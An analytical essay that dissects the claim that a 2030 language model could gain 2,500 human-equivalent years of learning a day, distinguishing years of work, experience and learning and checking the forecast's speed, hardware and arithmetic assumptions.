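# Converting machine speed into human-equivalent years of learning

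## What a human-equivalent year can measure

Forecasters sometimes express what an artificial intelligence system can do as an amount of human time. They estimate how much text the system could read or write, then divide by how much a person gets through in a year. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a machine-learning researcher's forecast of language models at the end of the decade, gives a figure of 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day. It is unclear what that figure counts, because a year of learning could mean a year spent studying or the progress a person makes in a year, and someone can study for a year and make little progress.

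### Models, weights and running copies

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the network has learned. Text passes through the network as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To train a model, a developer feeds it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output misses its target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, the first and broadest stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model on narrower material or reward it for good answers.

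When training ends, the developer can load the same weights onto as many machines as it can afford, and each copy handles its own input. Ordinary use does not change the weights. A lawyer usually gets better over a year of answering clients' questions, but a copy of a model that answers questions for a year ends with the weights it started with, unless the developer collects some of that text and trains on it. Developers do update their models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts, but answering and training are separate operations, so a year of answering may include no training.

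### Work, experience and learning

A human-equivalent year can measure three quantities, which need separate names. A *year of work* is the output one person would produce in a year. A *year of experience* is a year's worth of data, play or interaction that a system processes, regardless of what it learns. A *year of learning* is the knowledge or skill a person would gain in a year.

Suppose a student rereads the same page of a textbook every day for a year. She gains a year of experience as a reader, but she probably learns most of the page's content within a week, so her learning amounts to a small fraction of a year. If she also copies out the page each time, she produces a year of work without learning anything beyond that page.

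A token count and an agreed human reading or thinking speed are enough to calculate a machine's years of work and years of experience. Years of learning are harder to measure, because that requires testing the machine before and after and comparing its gain with a person's. Steinhardt's 2,500 years come from counting copies and hours, so by these definitions they are years of experience. They would be years of learning only if the model learned as much from each hour as a person does, that is, if its sample efficiency matched a person's.

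Education researchers faced the same difficulty, because children learn more from a year of school in some countries than in others. To correct for this, the World Bank publishes an adjusted figure, which Our World in Data's *Learning-adjusted years of schooling* (2025) explains. The Bank multiplies the years of school a child can expect by the country's average test score divided by 625, which represents a high-performing system. Ten years of school in a country that averages 400 therefore count as 6.4. The correction is crude, since the tests cover only certain grades and subjects, but it separates attendance from learning.

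The reverse conversion, from a measured gain to a number of years, has worked badly. In RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), John Pane and Matthew Baird converted a personalised teaching programme's effect on reading into years of learning for eleventh-grade American pupils, who are about seventeen. One method gave plus 37 years and another gave minus 276, although both numbers described the same harm. The conversion divides the programme's effect by the progress an ordinary pupil makes in a year. At that age measured progress in reading is close to zero, so the result can be very large, and it changes sign if measured progress is negative. The plus 37 meant that pupils in the programme lost as much in one year as the comparison pupils would have lost in 37. Even the most stable case in the study, sixth-grade reading, ranged from five to fifteen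 weeks. Pane and Baird concluded that researchers, themselves included, should stop making such conversions.

How much learning a human-equivalent year represents depends on the person used for comparison. A beginner at chess improves a great deal in a year, while a grandmaster of forty may not improve at all. The same gain in playing strength could therefore equal a few months of learning at the beginner's rate and decades at the grandmaster's, or no finite number of years if the grandmaster has stopped improving. There is no reason to expect the conversion to be more reliable when the learner is a machine, and AI systems in several fields now work at or above expert level, where the conversion is least reliable. A claim about years of learning needs to specify the person, the starting level and the test.

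### Calendar years and working years

Even a year of work is ambiguous by a factor of about 4.4. A calendar year of unbroken thought has 8,760 hours, while a person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, counts a month as 167 working hours, which is also about 2,000 a year.

Steinhardt uses calendar years because a computer can run around the clock. In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rose Hadshar calculated how many people it would take to match another of the forecast's figures, 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Nine million people could do it if they never slept or stopped thinking. Hadshar assumed that people work eight hours a day, five days a week and fifty weeks a year, and arrived at about 40 million, which is not far short of the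 whole labour force of Germany. Both headcounts are correct. By the same conversion, 2,500 calendar years of thought are about 11,000 working years, so a writer who doesn't specify the kind of year can make the number bigger or smaller at will.

For learning, the choice can also understate how much the machine learns. A person's year of learning comes from perhaps 2,000 hours of study. A copy that runs nonstop for a calendar year at human speed gets through more than four times as much material, and if it learned as much from each hour, it would gain more than four years of human learning.

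### Serial speed and throughput

Five machines thinking at human speed and one machine thinking at five times human speed both produce five years of work in a calendar year. Their throughput, the total output of all copies per unit of time, is the same. They differ in serial speed, which is how fast a single copy gets from one step to the next. If a problem would take one person ten years because each step needs the result of the step before, the fast machine solves it in two years, while the five slower machines take ten because only one of them can work at a time.

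It is unclear how often this matters. In a comment on Hadshar's post, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has made his own forecasts of AI progress, said that learning might eventually be limited by serial thinking time, at which point more copies would not help. Hadshar asked for examples and wrote that people said some mathematical problems were like this, but that the idea remained vague.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the difference between computation that can run in parallel and computation that must run in sequence. Its first example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may require the same total computation as a single hard one, but extra processors shorten only the time needed for the easy puzzles.

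In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, a problem is parallel if some circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a power of the input's size and a depth (the number of sequential steps) that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the logarithm, so the number of sequential steps grows modestly. Problems that no such circuit can solve are inherently serial. The paper's candidates include predicting the motion of colliding bodies, making decisions in sequence, and answering mathematical questions.

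That only partly answers Hadshar. It assumes that some tractable problems are inherently serial, which complexity theorists widely believe but haven't proved. The theory also deals with worst cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

Most large projects mix both kinds of work, and Amdahl's law, a result in computer engineering, limits how much extra workers can speed them up. If a share *s* of a job must run in sequence, then *N* equal workers speed it up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). However large *N* becomes, the factor never exceeds 1/*s*. If a tenth of the job must run in sequence, a million copies finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy.

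The same distinction decides what counts as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", since a manager could hand them to a thousand people. Debugging a complicated program is a long task because each repair exposes the next fault. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is another quantity in units of human time, but it measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model takes. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

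A model's time horizon is different from the amount of work it can do. Enough copies of a model with a one-hour horizon could produce a thousand years of work in one-hour pieces and still fail at nearly every job that takes one person a month. The horizon also varies with the kind of task. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

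### Two senses of learning

In a comment, Davidson made another distinction, between two senses of "learning". A system learns in the first sense when it "improves its own understanding", and in the second when it "produces knowledge for the rest of the world to use", as scientists do when they publish. People don't usually separate the two when they talk about research, because a scientist who discovers something generally comes to understand it in the process.

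In a language model, learning and discovery can be completely separate. A running copy may find a new proof that mathematicians can read and build on, while its weights don't change. During training, the model learns calculus without anyone else learning anything new.

Hadshar uses a single figure, 2,500 years a day, to measure both learning and output. The post concludes that such a system would do a third of the learning of all the world's PhD students and ten times the work of all AI researchers. Davidson thought the comparisons held for knowledge produced for others but were too high for the system's own improvement, mainly because a model is likely to need far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

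He may have conceded too much about output. A year of a machine's output matches a year of a researcher's only if the two are about equally useful, and token counts do not measure usefulness. Steinhardt warned readers to think of a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human", because the model would fail at some things people find easy and master others they find hard.

### Speed and intelligence

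All these units measure amounts. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter argued that more speed need not make a mind more intelligent. He pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster.

The argument concerns an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, and its environment. If both speed up by the same factor, there is no net effect unless they are compared with an outside clock. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions up to some limit on what anyone can extract from a fixed amount of information. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster, for example, would still have to wait for the reaction. In the units defined above, a faster agent in an unchanged world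 does more years of work per calendar year but gets little or no extra experience of that world.

Hutter describes a society of software minds whose virtual world accelerates along with them. The inhabitants notice no change unless they can look out, in which case people outside seem to slow down. People outside see events in the virtual world speed up until they can no longer follow them, and from then on they could not tell whether the minds were also becoming more intelligent. If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, each mind's intelligence stays bounded. The society may produce more inventions per year, but it is uncertain whether it becomes more intelligent as a whole. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but that nobody knows how far this scales.

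Hutter's clearest example is tic-tac-toe, where a player who already has a perfect strategy gains nothing from thinking faster. Few problems worth forecasting are like this. Hutter grants that many algorithms give better answers with more computation, and that it is hard to separate speed from intelligence. Later language models are evidence for both points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to models that reason at length in writing before they answer. These models do markedly better in mathematics and other fields where someone can check each step, though they sometimes fill the extra time with irrelevant or repetitive text.

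## How fast a machine thinks and what the hardware allows

Every conversion into human years needs an estimate of how fast the machine thinks compared with a person. Writers have estimated this by comparing electronic components with neurons, words per minute, or the time taken to complete a whole task. Their estimates range from less than human speed to ten million times human speed.

### Electronic switches and neurons

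The largest speed-up estimates come from the speed of individual components. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, noted in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. They concluded that a brain a million times faster than a human one should be physically possible, at the same size and with the same software. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a brain would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours. Bostrom used the same factor in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), to say that a millennium of intellectual work would fit into one working day.

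Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, made a similar calculation in a TED talk, which Digitalcast transcribes. He imagined an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He reasoned that because "electronic circuits function about a million times faster than biochemical ones", the machine should also think a million times faster and would do 20,000 years of work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, so his figure is correct after rounding.

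Bostrom and Yudkowsky were discussing an "upload", a particular brain scanned and run as a program. If the same program runs on a computer a million times faster, every thought finishes a million times sooner. But Harris applied the factor to a machine running some other program, which wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster than a brain. The time a thought takes also depends on how many steps the program needs and what each step has to wait for.

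The conversion factor depends on which parts of the brain and the computer one compares. In an excerpt from *Superintelligence* that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most 200 times a second, with a processor that runs two billion clock cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the book, gives a ratio of only about two million for signal speed. A more cautious estimate assumes that the work of one neural firing takes 1,000 clock cycles, which lowers the first ratio to about 10,000. A year of thought would take three seconds at the highest of these ratios and 53 minutes at the lowest.

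Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why AI models produce text far more slowly than their chips' clocks tick. The clock in a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, but useful operations take many ticks. On NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs around 200 of these in sequence for each token (roughly a word), so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, and a single stream of text is produced at about 50 tokens a second.

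Erdil went further and denied that models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimates that the brain does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, the A100's successor, on 20 watts instead of 700, and that this would be enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. His conclusion seems too strong, because a conversion into years of work compares output, and nobody can write or think 1,000 words a second, whatever the brain's raw capacity.

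A chip engineer who replied to Erdil defended the millionfold figure as a claim about what someone could build. An H100 has roughly 560,000 multipliers, which all of a model's weights share. Giving each of 175 billion weights its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as much silicon, and the result could run perhaps a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that a much larger machine of this kind, with a million billion multipliers, would cover so much area that the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer proposed connecting thousands of separate chips with optical links, but granted that the same silicon earns more in slower systems that share hardware. The component ratio may therefore indicate a distant upper limit on speed, but it doesn't apply to a model that runs on existing chips.

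### Words per minute

Steinhardt's forecast compares machines and people in words per minute. Its human baseline is 380 words per minute, a psychologist's estimate of how fast people think in flashes of words rather than full sentences. Steinhardt also noted that people read about 300 words a minute and can follow speech at about 400, so 380 is one of several plausible figures.

Steinhardt's collaborator Lev McKinney timed the models of April 2023 by having them count upwards from one. GPT-3.5-turbo produced about 1,200 words a minute, three times human speed, and GPT-4 produced about 370, almost exactly human speed. GPT-4 had sped up to about 540 by the time the forecast appeared. Steinhardt predicted that models in 2030 would run at five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. Larger models run more slowly on the same hardware.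 In one family of open models, making the model *k* times bigger cut its speed by a factor of about *k* to the power 0.6. Better chips and software increase speed, and Steinhardt said he was very uncertain which effect would be larger.

By 2026 the faster models had passed the top of that range. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a table of speeds for 7 June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second, xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex at 195. Despite the table's title, these are serial speeds, the rate at which one request receives its text. Larger models can be slower. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, ran at 78.1 tokens a second in August. Steinhardt's baseline is equivalent to about 8.4 tokens a second, so these models write at 9 to 26 times human thinking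 speed.

Those multiples change a great deal with the human activity in the denominator:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 (1,900 words a minute) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (about 3,500) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (about 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 12 times | 22 times | 62 times |
| Reading | 300 | 6 times | 12 times | 33 times |
| Thinking in condensed phrases | 380 | 5 times | 9 times | 26 times |
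| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 0.45 times | 0.8 times | 2.4 times |

The last row comes from the same psychological study as the 380. If people expand their flashes of thought into complete sentences, the word count rises about tenfold. One argument for using that row is that a language model usually writes its reasoning in something close to full sentences, so its words should be compared with human words of the same kind. But an office that wants a report typed will care about typing speed, which Erdil puts at perhaps one word a second. By that standard, even the 2030 forecast is more than thirty times human speed. Both choices are defensible, but the human speeds they use differ by a factor of seventy.

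### What long reasoning does to the count

Comparing words also assumes that a machine and a person need the same number of words to do the same work. Steinhardt pointed out that language models are wordy, which makes them look faster than they are, but also that they produce code and referenced arguments, which people write far more slowly than they think.

Token counts may not reflect how much work a model does, and models that reason at length before answering have made this problem harder to ignore. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) records that DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, used about 190 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, while the median for comparable models on the same tests was 47 million. At Steinhardt's human rate, these totals equal eight and a half months and about two months of unbroken thought. Treating tokens as a measure of work would imply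 that DeepSeek's model did four times as much, but the figures show only that it wrote more.

Much of this reasoning is hidden from the user, so the person doing the conversion must also decide whether to count it. Suppose a model running at 100 tokens a second writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 500-token answer, taking 55 seconds in total. The model thinks at twelve times human speed if every token counts, but if only the answer counts, it produces about nine tokens a second, which is barely faster than a person thinks.

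### Time on whole tasks

Timing a finished task avoids the problem, since the number of words no longer matters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which publishes the *LLM Leaderboard*, used to rank models by tokens per second, but by November 2026 it had switched to minutes per task. The fastest models in its *Comparison of Models* were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes and GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.1, both at low reasoning effort.

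These times rank models against one another. Calculating a ratio to human speed would also require people's times on the same tasks, done to the same standard. Even then, the ratio would describe a whole system, not only a mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends measuring response speed separately from cognitive abilities, because speed depends partly on how a system approaches a problem and partly on its hardware and network. Running the same model on better chips makes it faster but no more capable.

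METR has collected human times for many software tasks and uses them to derive a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure the model's speed. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, and it would be the same if GPT-4 ran ten times faster or needed a week for every task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtains the human times. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's figure instead.

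Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve relating the time tasks take humans to how hard they are for AI systems, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both grew tenfold.

The most useful remaining evidence on whole tasks is METR's general observation that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. But a machine that has only just become able to do something may well be slow at it. Erdil noted that chess programs running on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more thinking time than their opponents. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level under normal match conditions.

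### Why each token has to wait

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* explains that a provider therefore cannot speed up a single user's text by computing its tokens in parallel. The chips must also read the model's weights from memory for every token. A model with 175 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 175 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so reading at that rate allows no more than 12 tokens a second, or about 520 words a minute, no matter how fast the chip can multiply.

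Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* works through a smaller case, a stack of 16 weight matrices totaling half a gigabyte on one A100. (A forward pass is the computation that yields one token.) For one input, reading the weights takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip's arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip handles 256 inputs together, it still reads the weights only once. Memory access then takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400, so the chip does 256 times the work while each input waits only slightly longer.

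This is why serial speed costs more than throughput. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Pope gives batch size as the main reason AI companies can charge extra for faster output. A small batch finishes sooner but spreads the cost of reading the weights over fewer customers. Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading the stored record of each conversation, because each record belongs to one user and the chips must read it separately.

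Engineers can ease the limit in several ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, so the hardware has far less to read. It also comes with an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in a single pass. Inception's Mercury 2 drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, rather than writing strictly from left to right. It tops MEO Advisors' table at 1,075 tokens a second, about 127 times Steinhardt's human rate.

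The memory on a GPU's processor die delivers tens of terabytes a second, many times what an A100 gets from its main memory, but holds only about a tenth of a gigabyte, according to *Hardware*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's model would fill this memory on 16,000 such chips. Companies such as Cerebras make enormous specialised chips partly so that more of a model fits in this fast memory.

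### Trading copies for speed

A provider can also split each weight matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. In Steinhardt's example, four A100s in a two-by-two grid cut the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6, with no loss of efficiency. Efficiency falls only when the blocks become so small that the chips spend more time moving data than multiplying.

Past that point, Steinhardt's rule applies, and serial speed can rise by a factor of *k*² if throughput falls by a factor of *k*. A chip's share of the arithmetic is proportional to the area of its block times the number of inputs in the batch. If the side of the block and the batch both shrink by a factor of *k*, each chip has *k*³ times less to do, but it works at 1/*k* of its former efficiency, so it finishes *k*² times sooner. Output per chip falls by a factor of *k*, because each batch finishes *k*²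 times sooner but needs *k*² times as many chips and has 1/*k* as many inputs. On fixed hardware, the provider trades every *k*³ copies of the model for one that is *k*² times faster.

If *k* = 5, a provider running 125 copies, each at five times human speed, gets 625 years of work per calendar year. It could instead use the same chips to run one copy 25 times faster, at 125 times human speed. That copy would do only 125 years of work per calendar year, a fifth as much, but a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year would take it about three days.

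Steinhardt misapplies this rule to a large fleet in his forecast. He starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and says that the same hardware could run a fifth as many at 125 times human speed, giving 360,000 years of work in three days. But a fifth as many copies, each 25 times faster, would produce five times as much as before, while under the rule output should fall to a fifth. The hardware could actually run 1.8 million divided by 125, or 14,400 copies. They would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need about 2.4 months to reach 360,000. The mistake overstates the fast option's output by a factor of 25.

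The rule also stops working once the fixed delays in starting an operation and passing data between chips take up most of the time. Steinhardt puts these delays at about 1.5 microseconds per matrix multiplication on A100s, with 160 multiplications in sequence for a large model of the time. That limits speed to about 4,200 tokens a second, or 500 times human speed. With Erdil's figures of 4.5 microseconds and 200 multiplications, the limit is about 1,100 tokens a second, or 130 times human speed. Steinhardt thought *k*² could probably reach 100 or more. Starting from five times human speed, a *k*² of 100 would reach the higher limit, and *k* = 5 would come close to the lower one.

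Newer chips do not necessarily raise the speed a provider can reach before efficiency starts to fall. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads has risen over the generations. Newer chips therefore need bigger blocks and batches to stay busy. In the simplest case of Steinhardt's formula, the shortest efficient time for a multiplication grows with the square of a chip's arithmetic speed and shrinks with the cube of its memory speed. According to the figures in the 2023 forecast, the H100 multiplies about six times as fast as the A100 but reads memory only one and a half times as fast. Its shortest efficient time is therefore about twelve times longer, although it is much better for total output.

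## The estimate of 2,500 years of learning a day

Steinhardt's 2,500 years come from running a very large number of copies at once. A million copies of a model running at human speed get 2,740 years of experience between them in a day. Steinhardt credits the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Copies with identical weights can share what each learns, so a chatbot that talks with a million people at once gets 114 years of conversation every hour.

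In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt estimates that a developer could run a million copies of the model in 2030. He reaches this estimate in two ways, one based on the computing power used to train the model and the other on the number of people who use it.

### The estimate from training compute

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications). The trained model uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so it could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens with as many operations as its training took. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed, a person would need 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years, to think that many tokens.

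Steinhardt calls this ratio of training compute to running compute the "training overhang", and it depends on how much text the developer trains on. Learning from one token takes about as much compute as producing three, because training involves calculating changes to the weights as well as making a prediction. The 9 × 10¹¹ tokens that GPT-3's training compute could produce therefore correspond to 300 billion tokens of training text. If a developer trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text, the training compute could run that model for ten times as many years.

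Steinhardt projects the GPT-3 figure to 2030 in three steps:

| Step | Multiply by | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 3,400 |
| Growth in training compute | 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's excess size | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Allowance for limited data | about 0.7 | 1.8 million |

He expects the 2030 model to take 10²⁸ operations to train, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. His estimate lies between a projection from more than 500 past models and a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how best to use a given amount of training compute, the size of the model and the amount of text should each grow as the square root of compute, which here means about 180-fold. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for the compute used to train it, so a model of the right size would have had four times the overhang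 to begin with.

The allowance for data is mostly judgement. If developers ran short of good text and could train on only eight times as much as before, the overhang would grow 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If models wrote the missing text, it might grow 300-fold. In the method Steinhardt considers, a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each question and the developer trains on perhaps five of them, so each useful example takes far more compute than existing text would. He settled on 100-fold growth in the overhang.

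Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and then by 100 gives 1.36 million years, not 1.8 million, which would take an increase of about 130-fold. The low end of his range doesn't match either, because he allows for an increase as small as 12-fold, which would give about 160,000 years, but his range is 0.4 to 10 million. An error of a third in the central figure matters little, though, since the range covers only the middle half of his probability and he thinks it is probably too narrow.

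Steinhardt divides the years of work by the length of the training run to get the number of copies. If the run lasted 1.2 years, the chips used for it could run 1.8 million ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed. He treats 1.2 years as an upper limit on the run's length. A developer who finished the same training in three months would need more chips and could afterwards run 7.2 million copies. Steinhardt gives a range for years of work but not for learning. With a 1.2-year run, his range implies 330,000 to 8.3 million copies, or roughly 900 to 23,000 years of learning a day.

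The division also assumes that chips process tokens as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it, and how far that holds depends on the job. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips, as of late 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. If the model read 8,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. If it read 128,000 tokens for the same length of reply, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as many. Steinhardt's method doesn't distinguish between reading and writing, so a developer with enough chips for 1.5 million copies by his count might be able to run far fewer copies at human writing speed when they are working through long documents.

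### The estimate from users

If a million people are querying a model at once, its owner must have enough hardware to answer them all. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text and put the total at 50,000 person-days of text a day, or about five and a half minutes per user. He thought it plausible that a future chatbot would have twenty times as many users, about 250 million a day, and would then produce a million person-days of text a day. He noted that Facebook had two billion daily users.

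Steinhardt also estimates 130,000 years of work and 125 years of learning a day for GPT-4, and the learning figure seems to come from these user numbers. With his rounding, 50,000 person-days are exactly 125 years. The compute method would have given about 300 years if GPT-4 had also trained for 1.2 years. So the number of users seems to have set the limit for GPT-4, although its developer had enough chips to run more copies.

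The problem with using this estimate for learning is that the person-days count text the model writes for its users, while anything new it could learn has to come from what they write back, the documents they supply or the results of what it tries. Someone who receives 2,900 tokens of answers in a day may have typed only a few dozen words. A million person-days of output therefore show that the owner can run a million copies, but they are weak evidence of how much new information those copies receive.

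### The four premises

Neither estimate reaches years of learning without further assumptions. The whole argument needs four premises:

1. In 2030 a developer can run at least a million copies at human speed.
2. Each copy takes in new data as fast as a person does.
3. The developer can combine what the copies learn into one set of weights with little loss.
4. A copy learns as much from each hour of that data as a person would.

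Steinhardt argues at length for the number of copies, and both of his estimates support it. He argues more briefly that the copies' lessons can be combined, pointing out that developers routinely train on batches of millions of tokens and that theory predicts little loss below a critical batch size. The user estimate is weak evidence about the supply of data. The compute estimate doesn't address it, since a million copies could all read the same page.

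He doesn't argue for the fourth premise. He describes "copies of a model learning in parallel at human speed", but in his calculation human speed means processing 500 tokens of text a minute. The phrase makes this sound like a rate of learning.

One reader of the forecast objected that people learn actively. They look for gaps in what they know, follow a subject for years and go back to connect one part with another. A chatbot that learns from its conversations has to take whatever questions arrive. Users also tend to ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The reader accepted that such a system might learn a great deal, but doubted that human-equivalent years usefully described what it would know. The objection applies to both the second and the fourth premises, though it is weaker if the developer chooses what the copies practise.

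A rough formula shows how much depends on each premise. If *N* is the number of human-speed copies, then

years of learning per day = (*N* / 365) × *d* × *p* × *e*

where *d* is the share of what the copies process that is new, *p* is the share of the lessons that survives when the developer combines them, and *e* is how much a copy learns from an hour of new material compared with a person. Steinhardt's figure sets all three to 1. If each were a half, a million copies would gain about 340 years a day. If *e* alone were a hundredth, they would gain 27 years a day, or 10,000 in a calendar year. The total can therefore stay large even if machines are much worse learners than people, as long as enough of the material is new and the lessons add up. The formula treats the three factors as independent, which is generous. Copies that see similar material have less to add to one another's lessons.

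### Checking the arithmetic

A million days is 2,740 years, so Steinhardt's 2,500 is about 9% too low. He also rounded 1.5 million copies down to one million. Without either rounding, the compute estimate would give 4,100 years of learning a day.

Hadshar noticed that the estimate of 2,500 years leaves out the model's fivefold speed and suggested in a footnote that including it would give about 13,500. For the compute estimate, this would count the speed twice, because Steinhardt's figure of 1.5 million measures total output in human-speed copies. If the model runs at five times human speed, the same hardware runs 300,000 copies, and their combined experience is still 4,100 years a day. The correction could make sense for the user estimate, where a million simultaneous users might mean a million copies each running five times as fast as a person. But Steinhardt describes a million copies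 at human speed in both cases, so the factor should be left out of the 2,500-year estimate.

The forecast's other well-known figure, 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, requires much more hardware. Since 2.4 months is a fifth of a year, the work would take 9 million human-speed copies, six times as many as the compute estimate provides. With 1.5 million copies it would take 1.2 years, as long as the training run. The mistake is to overlook that running the same number of copies five times as fast takes about five times the hardware. It already appears in Steinhardt's GPT-3 example, where 3,400 copies can do 3,400 years of work in a year, "or the same number of copies for 2.4 months at 5x human speed". The two figures would agree if training had taken 2.4 months instead of 1.2 years, but a developer with that much hardware could also run enough copies for nearly 25,000 years of learning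 a day. The estimate of 2,500 years a day uses the smaller number of copies, so this error doesn't inflate it.

The 2,500-year estimate also does not depend on the figure of 360,000 agents at 125 times human speed. That figure should have been 14,400 under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed. Davidson found the error, and Steinhardt corrected it in his own version of the post. Running fewer, faster copies would reduce the total learning per day. The chips that run 1.5 million copies at human speed could instead run about 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed, which would reduce the total from 4,100 years of experience a day to 820.

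### Comparison with human workforces

To put 2,500 years a day in perspective, Hadshar estimated how much various groups of people work or study in a day. About four million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would together match the machine.

| Group | Years of work or study per day | 2,500 years as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students worldwide | just over 8,000 | 0.3 |
| US Department of Defense employees | nearly 2,000 | 1.3 |
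| Amazon employees | about 900 | 2.8 |
| Mathematicians | just over 400 | 6 |
| AI researchers | nearly 200 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 1,700 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 3,000 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 7,500 |

Hadshar writes that the system would do thousands of times the work of the last three companies combined. The post's figures give a multiple of about 940, which is closer to the "thousand-x-ing" of AGI research that Hadshar mentions later. The companies' staff numbers date from when the post was written.

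The figure for PhD students is less certain. Hadshar started with 222 million people in higher education and assumed that one in 17 was working towards a doctorate, because about 17% of the world's people have completed higher education and 1% have a PhD. That makes 13 million PhD students. But the degrees people already hold are a poor guide to how many students are working towards each kind of degree now, so "a third of the learning of all PhD students" could be quite inaccurate.

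The machine's total is small compared with humanity's. A commenter on the post calculated that nine billion people working eight hours each would do 8.2 million years of work in a day, about 3,300 times as much. The comparison with AI researchers is more striking because there are few of them and a developer could assign every copy to the same field.

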